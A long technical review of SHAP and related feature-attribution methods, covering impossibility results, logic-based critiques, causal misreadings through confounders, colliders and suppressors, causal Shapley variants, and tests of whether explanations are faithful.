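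Bilodeau and colleagues then tested neural networks trained on eight standard data sets. Five were tables of data on wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, *E. coli* proteins and abalone age. The other three contained images of handwritten digits, images of clothing, and small colour photographs. The researchers trained ten networks on each data set, each from a different random starting point, and explained every network's predictions for 20 test inputs.

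To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. In the recourse task, the right answer was "increase" if the average output was higher above the feature's original value than below it. In the spurious-feature task, a feature counted as influential if moving it made the output vary more than it did in 80% of a comparison sample. The simulated user answered "increase" if the attribution was above a threshold, and "influential" if the attribution's absolute value was above it. They tried 40 thresholds to show the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

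SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) and LIME. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, so that their gradient at one point better predicted their behaviour nearby.

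These results are strong evidence against reading a direction from the sign of a SHAP value, but weaker evidence that the values contain no information about direction, because the simulated user's rule fails even for a straight line. If $f(x)=2x$ and the feature has a mean of 3, the SHAP value is +4 at $x=5$ and −4 at $x=1$. At $x=1$, a user applying the rule with a threshold of zero would lower the feature, although raising it always raises the output. A user who knew that the model was linear could divide each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean and get the slope of 2. The rule for spurious features has a similar flaw, since a feature close to its mean gets a small SHAP value however steep the line is.

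The choice of networks also matters, because the experiments included no tree ensembles, the models for which SHAP is most popular. Gradients would not be useful for tree ensembles, because a tree's output is constant between splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Querying the model directly

A user who wants to know what happens when a feature changes can change it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this as the reliable alternative and calculate how many runs the spurious-feature task requires. The user draws $n$ random values of the feature within a distance $\delta$ of the input. If the output changes for any of them, the user reports that the feature matters.

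This can miss a narrow spike between the values tried, so the guarantee requires a limit $L$ on how steep the model can be. A spike of height $\varepsilon$ must then be at least $2\varepsilon/L$ wide at its base, which gives

$$\text{specificity}=1,\qquad \text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

Suppose the steepness limit is 1 and the user wants to detect an output change of 0.01 when the feature changes by up to 0.05. Each run has a 0.4 probability of landing on the spike, so five runs find it more than 90% of the time. If the spike lies at the edge of the interval, only half of it is inside, and the user needs about 11 runs to pass 90%.

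The number of model runs needed grows quickly when features change together. For ten pixels that may contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs. This fits a probability of $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000, that a single run has the right combination. That is a lot of computation, but the SHAP explanation it replaces also takes a lot. Their own SHAP calculations for tabular data combined 500 sampled coalitions with 100 background cases, for a total of 50,000 combinations.

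Direct queries also have limits. The user must know which question to ask and can ask only one at a time. If the changed feature is correlated with others, a query may also create an impossible combination of values, as marginal SHAP can. And an applicant who learns how a bank's model responds to a higher income still doesn't know what would happen in life if their income rose.

### Heights and slopes

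One objection to the theorem is that training might never produce the awkward models it relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't exclude this, so they ran the experiments. The near-random results suggest that the usual reading of the sign is unreliable even for trained models, at least for the networks they tested.

Enouen and Liu think it is a mistake to test a SHAP value as if it described the slope of a curve, because it describes the curve's height at one point. Their example is the model $\cos(2\pi x_1)+\sin(2\pi x_2)$, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $\cos(2\pi x_1)$. At $x_1=\tfrac14$ this is zero, although the curve is at its steepest there. At $x_1=0$ the SHAP value reaches its maximum of 1, but the curve is flat. To find out whether a model uses a feature at all, they recommend checking whether the feature's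 SHAP values vary across many inputs.

This is a good defence of the definition, and it is mostly consistent with the theorem. Someone who reads "+4,000 for income" as advice to earn more still makes the error that Bilodeau and colleagues describe. They cite published work that uses attributions this way to decide which features to adjust for a fairer outcome.

Enouen and Liu add that SHAP can answer every one of the theorem's questions if the user computes it for a series of inputs, varying one feature and keeping the others fixed. They call the result a SHAP trace. They are correct, but the user gains little, because by local accuracy the SHAP values at each input add up, with the base value, to the model's output there. The user could have got the same answers by running the model once per input. Using only the SHAP values of the varied feature can fail to answer the questions when features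 interact.

### A feature that fixes the output and gets zero

The second line of criticism comes from researchers who explain models with formal logic. It began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, which argues that even exact Shapley values can credit the wrong features. A feature that is irrelevant to a prediction can get a nonzero value, a relevant one can get zero, and the irrelevant one can rank higher. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) followed with an example of a decision tree with four features, in which the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

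Here, a feature is "relevant" if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose present values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that removing any feature from the set destroys the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing their values can change the prediction. Every relevant feature also belongs to at least one contrastive explanation.

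Suppose a bank refuses anyone with high debts or a low income, and an applicant has both. Either one alone guarantees the refusal, so the refusal has two abductive explanations with one feature each. Its only contrastive explanation contains both features, because the applicant would have to change both to get the loan. The applicant's number of children is in neither kind of explanation, so it is irrelevant.

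Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate the conflict with SHAP in a model of two yes/no features:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). When $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of $x_2$. The only abductive explanation and the only contrastive explanation both consist of $x_1$ alone, so $x_2$ is irrelevant.

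For the SHAP values, assume that all four inputs are equally common. The value function is then 0.75 with no feature known, 1 with only $x_1$ known, 1.25 with only $x_2$ known and 1 with both. The features are independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1.25)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25.$$

All the credit goes to $x_2$, which can't affect the output, and $x_1$, which fixes the output, gets a SHAP value of zero. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output by 0.25, but learning it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output by 0.25, so the two contributions cancel.

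Tracing $x_1$'s own SHAP values wouldn't reveal the problem at this input. If $x_1$ changes from 1 to 0 while $x_2$ stays at 1, the output rises from 1 to 1.5, but the SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero at both points. The change appears instead in the SHAP value of $x_2$, which rises from 0.25 to 0.75 although $x_2$ itself is unchanged. Enouen and Liu's check across many inputs works here, because the SHAP value of $x_1$ is +0.5 at (1, 0) and −0.5 at (0, 0).

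*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a general version with outputs of $1-6\alpha$, $1+2\alpha$, 1 and 1 in the order of the table; the example above has $\alpha=\tfrac14$. The SHAP value of $x_1$ at (1, 1) is always zero and that of $x_2$ is always $\alpha$, so increasing $\alpha$ raises the credit given to the irrelevant feature $x_2$ without limit. The paper also extends the result to models without jumps and to smooth ones.

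In one continuous model, both inputs range from 0 to 2. Near (1, 1), the output rises whenever $x_1$ rises, yet the SHAP value of $x_1$ at that point is again zero, as in the impossibility theorem. The irrelevant feature gets 0.25. (The average outputs that Létoffé and colleagues print for this model in 2026 would give 0.5, but they belong to a different example.)

### Corrected scores and nuSHAP

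The logicians' remedy keeps Shapley's rule and replaces the value function. Instead of an expected output, Létoffé and colleagues use

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the two-feature model, $v$ is 1 for every coalition that contains $x_1$ and 0 for the others, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Renaming or renumbering the outputs doesn't change the corrected scores, so they can also be used for classes such as "cat" and "dog" that have no natural numerical value.

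Unlike SHAP values, these scores don't divide up the prediction. They always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered an insurance premium. They also don't reflect the size of an effect once it counts as a change. For example, the model $1000x_1+0.001x_2$ has two yes/no features, both equal to 1 here. Only fixing both guarantees the exact output, so each gets a score of ½, although the first has a million times the effect of the second. For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues allow a tolerance below which two outputs count as the same. With a tolerance of 0.01, the scores become 1 and 0. The analyst has to choose the tolerance, much as a SHAP user has to choose the background data.

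Checking a guarantee can also be hard. According to *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026), fast algorithms can find an abductive explanation for a single decision tree. Finding one for random forests and boosted trees is hard in theory but manageable in practice. For neural networks, it was still impractical in 2022.

For complex models, their tool, nuSHAP, therefore has a second option of checking the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. A coalition passes if every input in the sample that shares its values has the same prediction. The tool then estimates the Shapley values by sampling orders of the features. The sample can be the training data, but continuous measurements then cause the same problem as for conditional SHAP. If a patient's exact values are unique, no input in the sample can violate a guarantee, so all the features get equal scores.

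Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, using the inputs that SHAP had generated as the sample. For each of 50 predictions per dataset and 20 digits, they measured how well the two tools agreed on the five most important features, with most of the weight on the top three. The measure is 0 when the lists have nothing in common and close to 1 when they match.

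They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, but average agreement varied widely across datasets. It was 0.84 for the iris data, where the maximum possible with four features is 0.94, and about 0.7 for another small table. It was between 0.05 and 0.2 for several larger tables and zero for the digits. SHAP was faster on the smallest tables, while nuSHAP was faster on the digits, taking 49 seconds per explanation compared with 281 for SHAP.

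The two tools compute different quantities, so they would disagree even if both were perfectly accurate. Low agreement therefore doesn't show which one is wrong, and it could count against SHAP only if logical relevance were the right standard of importance.

### Whether importance means logical relevance

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) supports this standard by citing Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a contribution of zero. In the two-feature model, $x_2$ has no influence on the output at (1, 1) as long as $x_1$ keeps its value, but the contribution of $x_2$ is 0.25.

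Whether this breaks the promise depends on what "influence" covers. Shapley's rule guarantees zero only to a player who never adds anything, and $x_2$ sometimes does. When $x_1$ is unknown, it may be 0, and then the output is −0.5 or 1.5 depending on $x_2$. The 0.25 therefore reflects the effect of $x_2$ in other cases. It correctly measures how much $x_2$ moves the expected output as the features become known in random order, but it is a bad guide to what would have to change for this output to change.

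The critics' case is stronger for $x_1$. Under Štrumbelj and Kononenko's axiom, a feature with no influence has a value of zero. Many users also assume the converse, that a feature with a value of zero has no influence, which the axiom does not imply. The example disproves the converse without any appeal to abductive explanations, because changing $x_1$ changes the output by 0.5 even though its SHAP value is zero. So a Shapley value near zero is not enough to show that a trial's eligibility criterion has no effect.

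*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that attribution and relevance might be two different measures, and argues that such values would mislead their users under any sensible interpretation. This seems too strong, because someone who has to predict the output before learning $x_1$ would be right to find $x_2$ informative. But few people who look at an explanation are in that position, since they usually know every feature of the case.

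Enouen and Liu, who mention both Huang and Marques-Silva's work and the impossibility theorem, offer a different diagnosis. They complain that critics have collected individual failures without identifying a common cause, and they attribute the failures to interactions between features. The two-feature model fits this account. At (1, 1), $x_1$ contributes +0.25 by itself, $x_2$ contributes +0.5, and the pair contributes −0.5. SHAP splits the −0.5 evenly between the two features, and $x_1$'s share of −0.25 cancels its own contribution. An explanation that listed the pair's contribution separately would show that $x_1$ matters.

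Interactions can't explain the impossibility theorem, however, because the loan model with income as its only feature has none. The problem there is that a single number can't describe a whole curve. Enouen and Liu's check, which compares the model with an additive one, would detect no problem in that loan model, but the sign of the SHAP value could still suggest the wrong direction for the effect of changing income.

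In a talk in July 2026, Marques-Silva called rigorous explanation with SHAP, LIME and the similar tool Anchors "a myth". Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that relied on SHAP. The proofs justify this where a conclusion depends on reading a zero as "no effect" or a positive sign as "increase this". They don't show how many published conclusions depend on these readings, or how often a model trained on real data behaves like the two-feature example.

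## Reading SHAP values as causes

The proofs concern what SHAP values reveal about a model, but many people want to learn from them about the world. Take a model that predicts whether a customer will renew a subscription, and a positive SHAP value for the number of bugs the customer has reported. A reader might draw any of these conclusions:

- The reported bugs raised the model's output for this customer.
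- Customers who report more bugs renew more often.
- Getting a customer to report more bugs would make them more likely to renew.

A SHAP value supports claims about the model, within the limits already described. Claims about prediction or causes need evidence about the data and the process that produced the data.

### Common causes

The SHAP library's own documentation includes an article, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, that warns users against reading SHAP values causally. It was written by Dillon, LaRiviere and three colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP. For their example, they simulated 10,000 customers, so they knew the true effect of every feature, and trained a tree ensemble on eight features. The three with the highest SHAP importance were the customer's discount, the money spent on advertising to them, and the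 bugs they had reported.

In the simulation, more reported bugs went with higher SHAP values, although reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and running into one made renewal less likely. This happened because need for the product was a confounder, a common cause of a feature and the target. Customers who need the product report more of the bugs they find and also renew more often. The data had no column for need, so the model used bug reports as a proxy for it. That helps a finance team forecast revenue, but an engineering team that read the SHAP values as causal effects would wrongly conclude that adding bugs would increase renewals.

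Large discounts had negative SHAP values despite their small positive effect on renewal, because the sales staff gave the largest ones to customers who seemed likely to leave.

Advertising had no effect in the simulation, but the model still estimated a positive one. The company spent more on advertising to heavy users and customers with a recent upgrade, and both groups would have renewed more often anyway. This time the confounders were in the data, but the model still relied on advertising because that one column summarised several others and the training procedure favoured simple models. This error is harder to catch than the one about bugs because people expect advertising to work.

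The SHAP values did match the true effect of the state of the economy, which was independent of the other features and of anything unmeasured. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is uncommon in real data unless someone has run an experiment.

When the confounders are in the data, an analyst can adjust for them with a method called double machine learning. For advertising, it has three steps:

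1. Train a model to predict advertising spend from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Test whether the part of advertising that the first model missed predicts the part of renewal that the second model missed.

In the simulation, this gave a p-value of 0.85, so there was no evidence that advertising had an effect. The same procedure can't correct the estimate for bug reports, because nobody measured how much each customer needed the product.

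### Effects that pass through another feature

A mediator is a feature through which another feature acts. In the simulation's code, one more sales call adds 0.005 to a customer's renewal score directly, 0.015 by leading to other interactions, and 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product. If sales calls, other interactions and product need were all columns in the data, and a model had learned the score's formula exactly, marginal SHAP would attribute only the direct 0.005 to a sales call, about an eighth of its total effect.

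A feature can affect the outcome and still have a SHAP value of zero. Suppose a gene variant shortens survival only by making tumours reach an advanced stage. A model that includes the stage doesn't need the gene to predict survival, so the gene's marginal SHAP value is zero. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mistake in clinical research. Adding genetic data to a model that already includes the state of the disease often improves its predictions very little, so researchers may conclude too early that genes don't matter.

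### Effects that are not there

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example in which a feature unrelated to a disease seems to protect people from it. A doctor tests patients for diabetes by measuring their blood glucose after breakfast. In the simulated data, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and 15% of patients have diabetes.

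Two patients each have a glucose reading of 135. One ate 30 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, which is too little to account for the reading, so the probability of diabetes is over 99%. The other ate 90 grams, which accounts for most of the reading, so the probability is about 2%. A good model therefore has to lower its estimate as breakfast gets bigger for the same glucose reading. Large breakfasts get negative SHAP values as a result, but this does not mean that a large breakfast prevents diabetes.

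Glucose is a collider here, meaning a variable with two relevant causes. The causes are unrelated in the population but become related among patients with the same glucose reading. A model compares such patients when it uses both columns.

The same mechanism can reverse a real effect. In Martin and Haufe's second example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and the model also uses current glucose and average blood sugar. Both blood measurements depend on body mass index and on diabetes. On its own, a high body mass index correctly indicates a higher risk, but its Shapley value is negative once the calculation averages over coalitions that include the blood measurements. This example is more dangerous than the breakfast one, because a reader without medical knowledge would have no reason to doubt the result.

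### Suppressors

The breakfast is a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. The smallest example has a target $z$ and a source of noise $d$. They are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and equal variances. The two features are

$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d,$$

and the model $f=x_1-x_2$ recovers the target perfectly.

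When $z=1$ and $d=2$, the features are $x_1=3$ and $x_2=2$, and the prediction is 1, compared with an average of 0. The formula for linear models gives marginal SHAP values of +3 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. The feature $x_2$ has no relation to the target, although its SHAP value of −2 looks like strong evidence against a high target.

Conditional SHAP reduces the problem without removing it. If only $x_1=3$ is known, the best estimate attributes half of it to the target, so $v=1.5$. If only $x_2$ is known, the estimate stays at 0, and with both it is 1. The SHAP values are

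$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1.5-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1.25,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1.5)=-0.25.$$

The −2 correctly describes the program, which subtracts whatever someone types into the second field. But more noise would raise both measurements equally and leave the prediction at 1, so the −2 doesn't even describe how noise affects the model's output.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how several other methods behave on a similar problem. The target is −1 or 1, and it affects the first feature but not the second, which is the suppressor. The noise in the two features has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. In the best possible classifier, the suppressor's weight is $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times that of the informative feature. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8,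 the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so anyone who judges importance by the size of the weights would rank the suppressor first. Permutation importance also credits the suppressor, with about a quarter of the informative feature's score in this case. The covariance between each feature and the model's output gives the suppressor a score of zero.

The group had already tested SHAP in simulations with known suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and several methods for neural networks all assigned importance to the suppressors. The 2023 analysis found a Shapley calculation that assigns a suppressor a value of zero, but Martin and Haufe say this holds only for that example and a particular approximation.

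Whether these results show an error depends on what the SHAP values are claimed to show. Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the target, and by that standard any credit for a suppressor is wrong. Someone debugging the model would disagree, because the model uses $x_2$ and would predict worse without it. The criticism is stronger when SHAP values are used to give advice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that the feature someone is advised to change may be a suppressor, and changing it would have no effect on the real outcome. It is unclear how often this happens, since the 2021 study describes the practical influence of suppressors as hard to estimate.

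### How often researchers make the leap

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, looked for such readings in business research. From more than 700 papers that cited SHAP or LIME, they collected 150 that used either method to explain a model. Of these, 91% used SHAP. In 63 of the 150 papers (42%), the researchers drew conclusions about the data rather than the model, and another 15% used wording that readers could take that way. About three quarters of the 63 appeared in leading journals.

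Most of the conclusions were about the direction of a feature's effect, the relative importance of features, or which few features mattered most. One paper used SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another to infer what satisfies hotel guests. Some papers recommended that policymakers increase the features with high SHAP values.

To test these readings, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features. A linear formula determined who got a loan, with a coefficient of 5 for credit score, 3 for income, −0.75 for late payments and 0 for sex. They trained a neural network that was 86% accurate and explained its predictions for 100 applicants. They checked whether the SHAP values had the same signs as the true effects, ranked the features in the same order and gave the same top features. SHAP did no better than random numbers on signs and ranking,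 and LIME did better than SHAP on all three measures.

A repeat of the test used 100 simulated data sets with independent features and no noise in the outcome. The models were 82% to 99% accurate, but with more than 20 features, SHAP values generally had the right sign less than half the time.

Most of this failure comes from comparing the sign of a SHAP value with the sign of a coefficient, which are different quantities. As with the straight line discussed earlier, the two signs are opposite for every applicant below the feature's mean. With symmetric features, even a perfect explanation of a perfect model would match the coefficient's sign only half the time. One simulated applicant, John, had no late payments, and this gave him his largest positive SHAP value. That is sensible as a statement about John, and becomes false only if a reader takes it to mean that late payments help. The near-random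 scores therefore measure how badly this common reading fails, not how badly SHAP describes the network.

Being married helped applicants slightly in the true formula, but John's marriage had a negative SHAP value. He is above the mean on this feature, so the flip can't explain the sign. The network had probably learned the wrong relationship, which happens easily when a feature has a small effect and is correlated with another, as marriage was with having a cosigner.

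Ragodos and colleagues removed the flip by dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean. This raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from about 0 to about 0.6. The signs became much more accurate for credit score but less accurate for marriage and cosigners. Even with a network that predicted almost perfectly, some signs were still wrong, because many different formulas can predict the same outcomes.

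Ragodos and colleagues also don't define their "true effects" clearly. An applicant's credit score depends partly on how much of their available credit they use, so credit use affects approval both directly and through the score. In the main text, the researchers use the total effect for features that depend on others, but in a footnote they use it for features that influence others. Only the footnote's version fits the usual meaning of a total effect. They acknowledge that outside a simulation, such an effect describes the data and is not causal without further assumptions. They recommend using SHAP to suggest hypotheses about the data, which researchers then have to test by other means.

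### Putting causes before effects

Several methods are intended to correct SHAP by adding a causal graph, a loop-free diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The methods differ in how much of the graph they require and how they use it.

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige introduced in 2020, need only a partial order. The analyst states which features come before which, and the calculation averages only over orders that respect this. Van de Wiel and colleagues give an example with genes $G$, disease state $D$ and another feature $C$, where $G$ must come before $D$. Of the six orders, three remain: $GDC$, $GCD$ and $CGD$. Disease state follows genes alone in one of them and follows both other features in two, so its value is

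$$\phi_D=\tfrac13\bigl[v(\{G,D\})-v(\{G\})\bigr]+\tfrac23\bigl[v(\{G,C,D\})-v(\{G,C\})\bigr].$$

The asymmetric version uses the conditional value function, so a gene that becomes known early also gets credit for what it reveals about the disease. Suppose half of all patients carry a gene variant, every carrier has an advanced tumour and nobody else does, and the model outputs 1 for an advanced tumour and 0 otherwise. A carrier's prediction is then 0.5 above average. As with the copied feature, marginal SHAP gives all of this difference to tumour stage, the column the model uses, while conditional SHAP splits it evenly between tumour stage and the gene. The asymmetric version gives it all to the gene.

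Van de Wiel and colleagues developed the method for data such as those from 845 patients with colorectal cancer, where they wanted to know how much genes matter to relapse-free survival. They didn't have to specify how age, sex and tumour location relate to the genes. Because the method needs so little knowledge, it can't distinguish an effect from an association. If an unmeasured factor caused both the gene activity and the advanced stage, the method would still give all the credit to whichever feature the analyst put first.

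### Intervening on features

Causal Shapley values, introduced by Tom Heskes and colleagues in 2020, change the value function instead. As Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, define it,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

To compute this, the analyst sets the features in $S$ to their values, lets these changes affect the features they cause, leaves everything else as it is in the population, and averages the model's output. Marginal SHAP can also be interpreted as an intervention, but on the model's input fields, which don't influence one another. The calculation above involves interventions in the world, so the analyst needs to know how the features affect one another and whether any share a hidden cause.

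In the tumour example, setting the gene to 1 also sets the stage to 1, and both features get 0.25. If a hidden factor caused both features, setting the gene would change nothing, and the gene would correctly get zero. The method does less well with suppressors. If $x_2$ is a cause of $x_1$, the values for the earlier case are +2 and −1, so the suppressor still gets a nonzero value.

A variant called do-Shapley replaces the model's output with the real outcome, $Y$. In the breakfast example, it gives zero to both features, because neither glucose nor carbohydrate causes diabetes. Martin and Haufe object that this removes too much, since glucose is clearly useful for diagnosis. But zero is the right value for both features if the question is what would prevent diabetes.

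Their own method, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), treats the feature of interest differently from the others. The analyst observes that feature and intervenes on the rest of the coalition:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)].$$

The method then averages these differences using the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets a patient's glucose to a fixed level, that level no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate reveals nothing about the disease. Breakfast therefore gets a value of zero, and its usefulness in interpreting the glucose reading is credited to glucose. Martin and Haufe prove that the method gives zero to any feature the graph separates from the target.

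They tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems, measuring how the importance of one feature changed when a second was added as context. Where the second feature was mostly a collider, conditioning on it often changed the first feature's importance a lot, while intervening on it left the importance unchanged. In the second diabetes example, the value for a high body mass index became positive again. They also tested the idea on measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph. One protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, but cc-Shapley kept the positive sign. A changed sign on real data doesn't prove that the new sign is right, but the graph contains the colliders that would produce such a reversal.

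A simpler way to avoid colliders would be to look at each feature alone. Martin and Haufe reject this because some features matter only in combination. Their printed example is a target that multiplies two features, each 0 or 1. It doesn't show this, since each feature alone changes the expected target by 0.25. The example works if the features are −1 or 1, because then neither feature alone changes the expected target.

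cc-Shapley takes a lot of computation because it trains two models for every feature and every coalition, which means more than 10,000 models for ten features. Its values also no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. In the suppressor case, they are 1.25 and 0, but the prediction is only 1 above average. Nor does cc-Shapley measure causes of the target. Glucose gets a high value because it indicates diabetes, although lowering a patient's glucose reading would not remove the disease.

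### Intervening on arrows

DAG-SHAP, by Sun and colleagues, gives credit to the arrows of the graph and then adds up the arrows that leave each feature. (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph.) Its calculation follows these steps:

1. List all the arrows, including those from the features to the model's output.
2. Put them in a random order in which arrows into a feature come before arrows out of it.
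3. Switch the arrows on one at a time, so that each passes on the value from the case being explained, and record the change in the average output.
4. Average over many such orders, and give each feature the total of its outgoing arrows.

In the suppressor case, the arrow from $x_2$ to $x_1$ gets +2, because a higher $x_2$ raises $x_1$, and the arrow from $x_2$ to the output gets −2. The two cancel, so $x_2$ gets 0 in total and $x_1$ gets 1. This matches what happens in the world, where changing the noise leaves the output the same.

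Sun and colleagues illustrate DAG-SHAP with a model that returns the larger of two features. The first feature is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second is the first plus another random number between 0 and 1. For the input (1, 2), they report DAG-SHAP values of 1.5 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, compared with causal Shapley values of 0.75 and 1.25. But they start from an output of 0 and then draw the random numbers from the population, whose average output is 1. If the population average is the starting point throughout, DAG-SHAP gives each feature 0.5, and causal Shapley gives 0.25 and 0.75. DAG-SHAP still gives the first feature more credit than causal Shapley does, but it no longer ranks that feature above the second.

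In the DAG-SHAP paper's experiments, the method came closest to a benchmark on one synthetic and two real data sets. With a neural network on the synthetic data, its mean absolute error against the benchmark was 6.8, compared with 19.8 for marginal SHAP, 31.0 for conditional SHAP, 58.8 for causal Shapley values and 78.9 for asymmetric ones. This is less impressive because the benchmark uses the idea behind DAG-SHAP itself, splitting each feature into one copy per arrow in the causal graph and adding up the copies' credit. The results therefore show that the algorithm computes the intended quantity and that the other methods compute different ones.

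### When the graph is wrong

The next table applies each method to the suppressor case and to the carrier of the gene variant. In the last column, the analyst mistakenly reverses the causal arrow, assuming that the tumour stage causes the gene variant. For cc-Shapley, the target in the tumour example equals the model's output.

| Method | Suppressor case: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Correct graph: gene, stage | Reversed arrow: gene, stage |
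|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 3, −2 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Causal Shapley | 2, −1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| cc-Shapley | 1.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5 |
| DAG-SHAP | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |

Reversing one arrow moves all the credit from the gene to the stage under asymmetric Shapley values and DAG-SHAP. The analyst cannot tell from the output that an arrow is wrong, because the values from these two methods, and from causal Shapley, add up to 0.5 under both graphs. A wrong arrow can also give a worse result than using no graph. If the analyst assumes that $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the suppressor case, the asymmetric value of the suppressor is −0.5, twice as far from zero as under conditional SHAP.

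Analysts rarely know the full graph. Bucur (2025), who helped introduce causal Shapley values, describes in slides an extension by Wang, Zhang and Fu that estimates the graph from data. It uses an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM, which assumes linear effects and noise that isn't normally distributed. Martin and Haufe used the same algorithm in their linear experiments, which met both assumptions by design. They write that finding a valid graph often takes expert knowledge.

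Even a correct causal graph of the features doesn't solve the problem with the bug reports. Asymmetric Shapley values, causal Shapley values and DAG-SHAP all divide up the output of the trained model, which is higher for customers who report more bugs because such customers tend to renew. Raising the number of reports therefore raises the output, whichever way the arrows between the features point. More bug reports wouldn't keep any customers, but to find that out the company would have to measure how much customers need the product, or run an experiment.

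## Experiments on whether SHAP values are faithful and stable

A company that only wants to know what its renewal model does can ignore the causes of renewal, but still needs SHAP values that describe the model correctly. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it agrees with what the model does, and stable if it stays the same when something that shouldn't affect it changes. An explanation can be stable without being faithful, since a method that always gave all the credit to the first column would be stable.

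### Deleting and inserting features

In a deletion test, the tester ranks the features by the size of their SHAP values, deletes the top ones and measures how much the model's output changes. If the ranking is faithful, this should change the output more than deleting features at random. In an insertion test, the tester starts with every feature absent and adds the top ones first, which should quickly bring the output close to the original prediction.

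As with absent features in SHAP, however, the tester has to put something in place of a deleted feature. Take the patient with both fever and cough, whose sickness score is 2. The effect of deleting the fever depends on what replaces it:

| Replacement for the fever | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 5 | +3 |
| A random person's value, if half of all people have a fever | 3.5 | +1.5 |
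| What the cough implies, if the two always occur together | 2 | 0 |

A deletion test needs a rule for replacing the deleted feature's value, and the same rules define the different kinds of SHAP values. A test therefore favours explanations that use its own rule, and it can give a low score to SHAP values that are correct under a different one. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and the same is true of deletion tests. Deleting a feature can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because the feature mattered.

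A test called Remove and Retrain avoids strange inputs by training a new model without the top features and measuring how much accuracy drops. But the result describes the new model rather than the original. If one column is a copy of another, the new model can use the copy without losing accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on the deleted column. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that analysts often cannot retrain the models they explain because they have no access to them.

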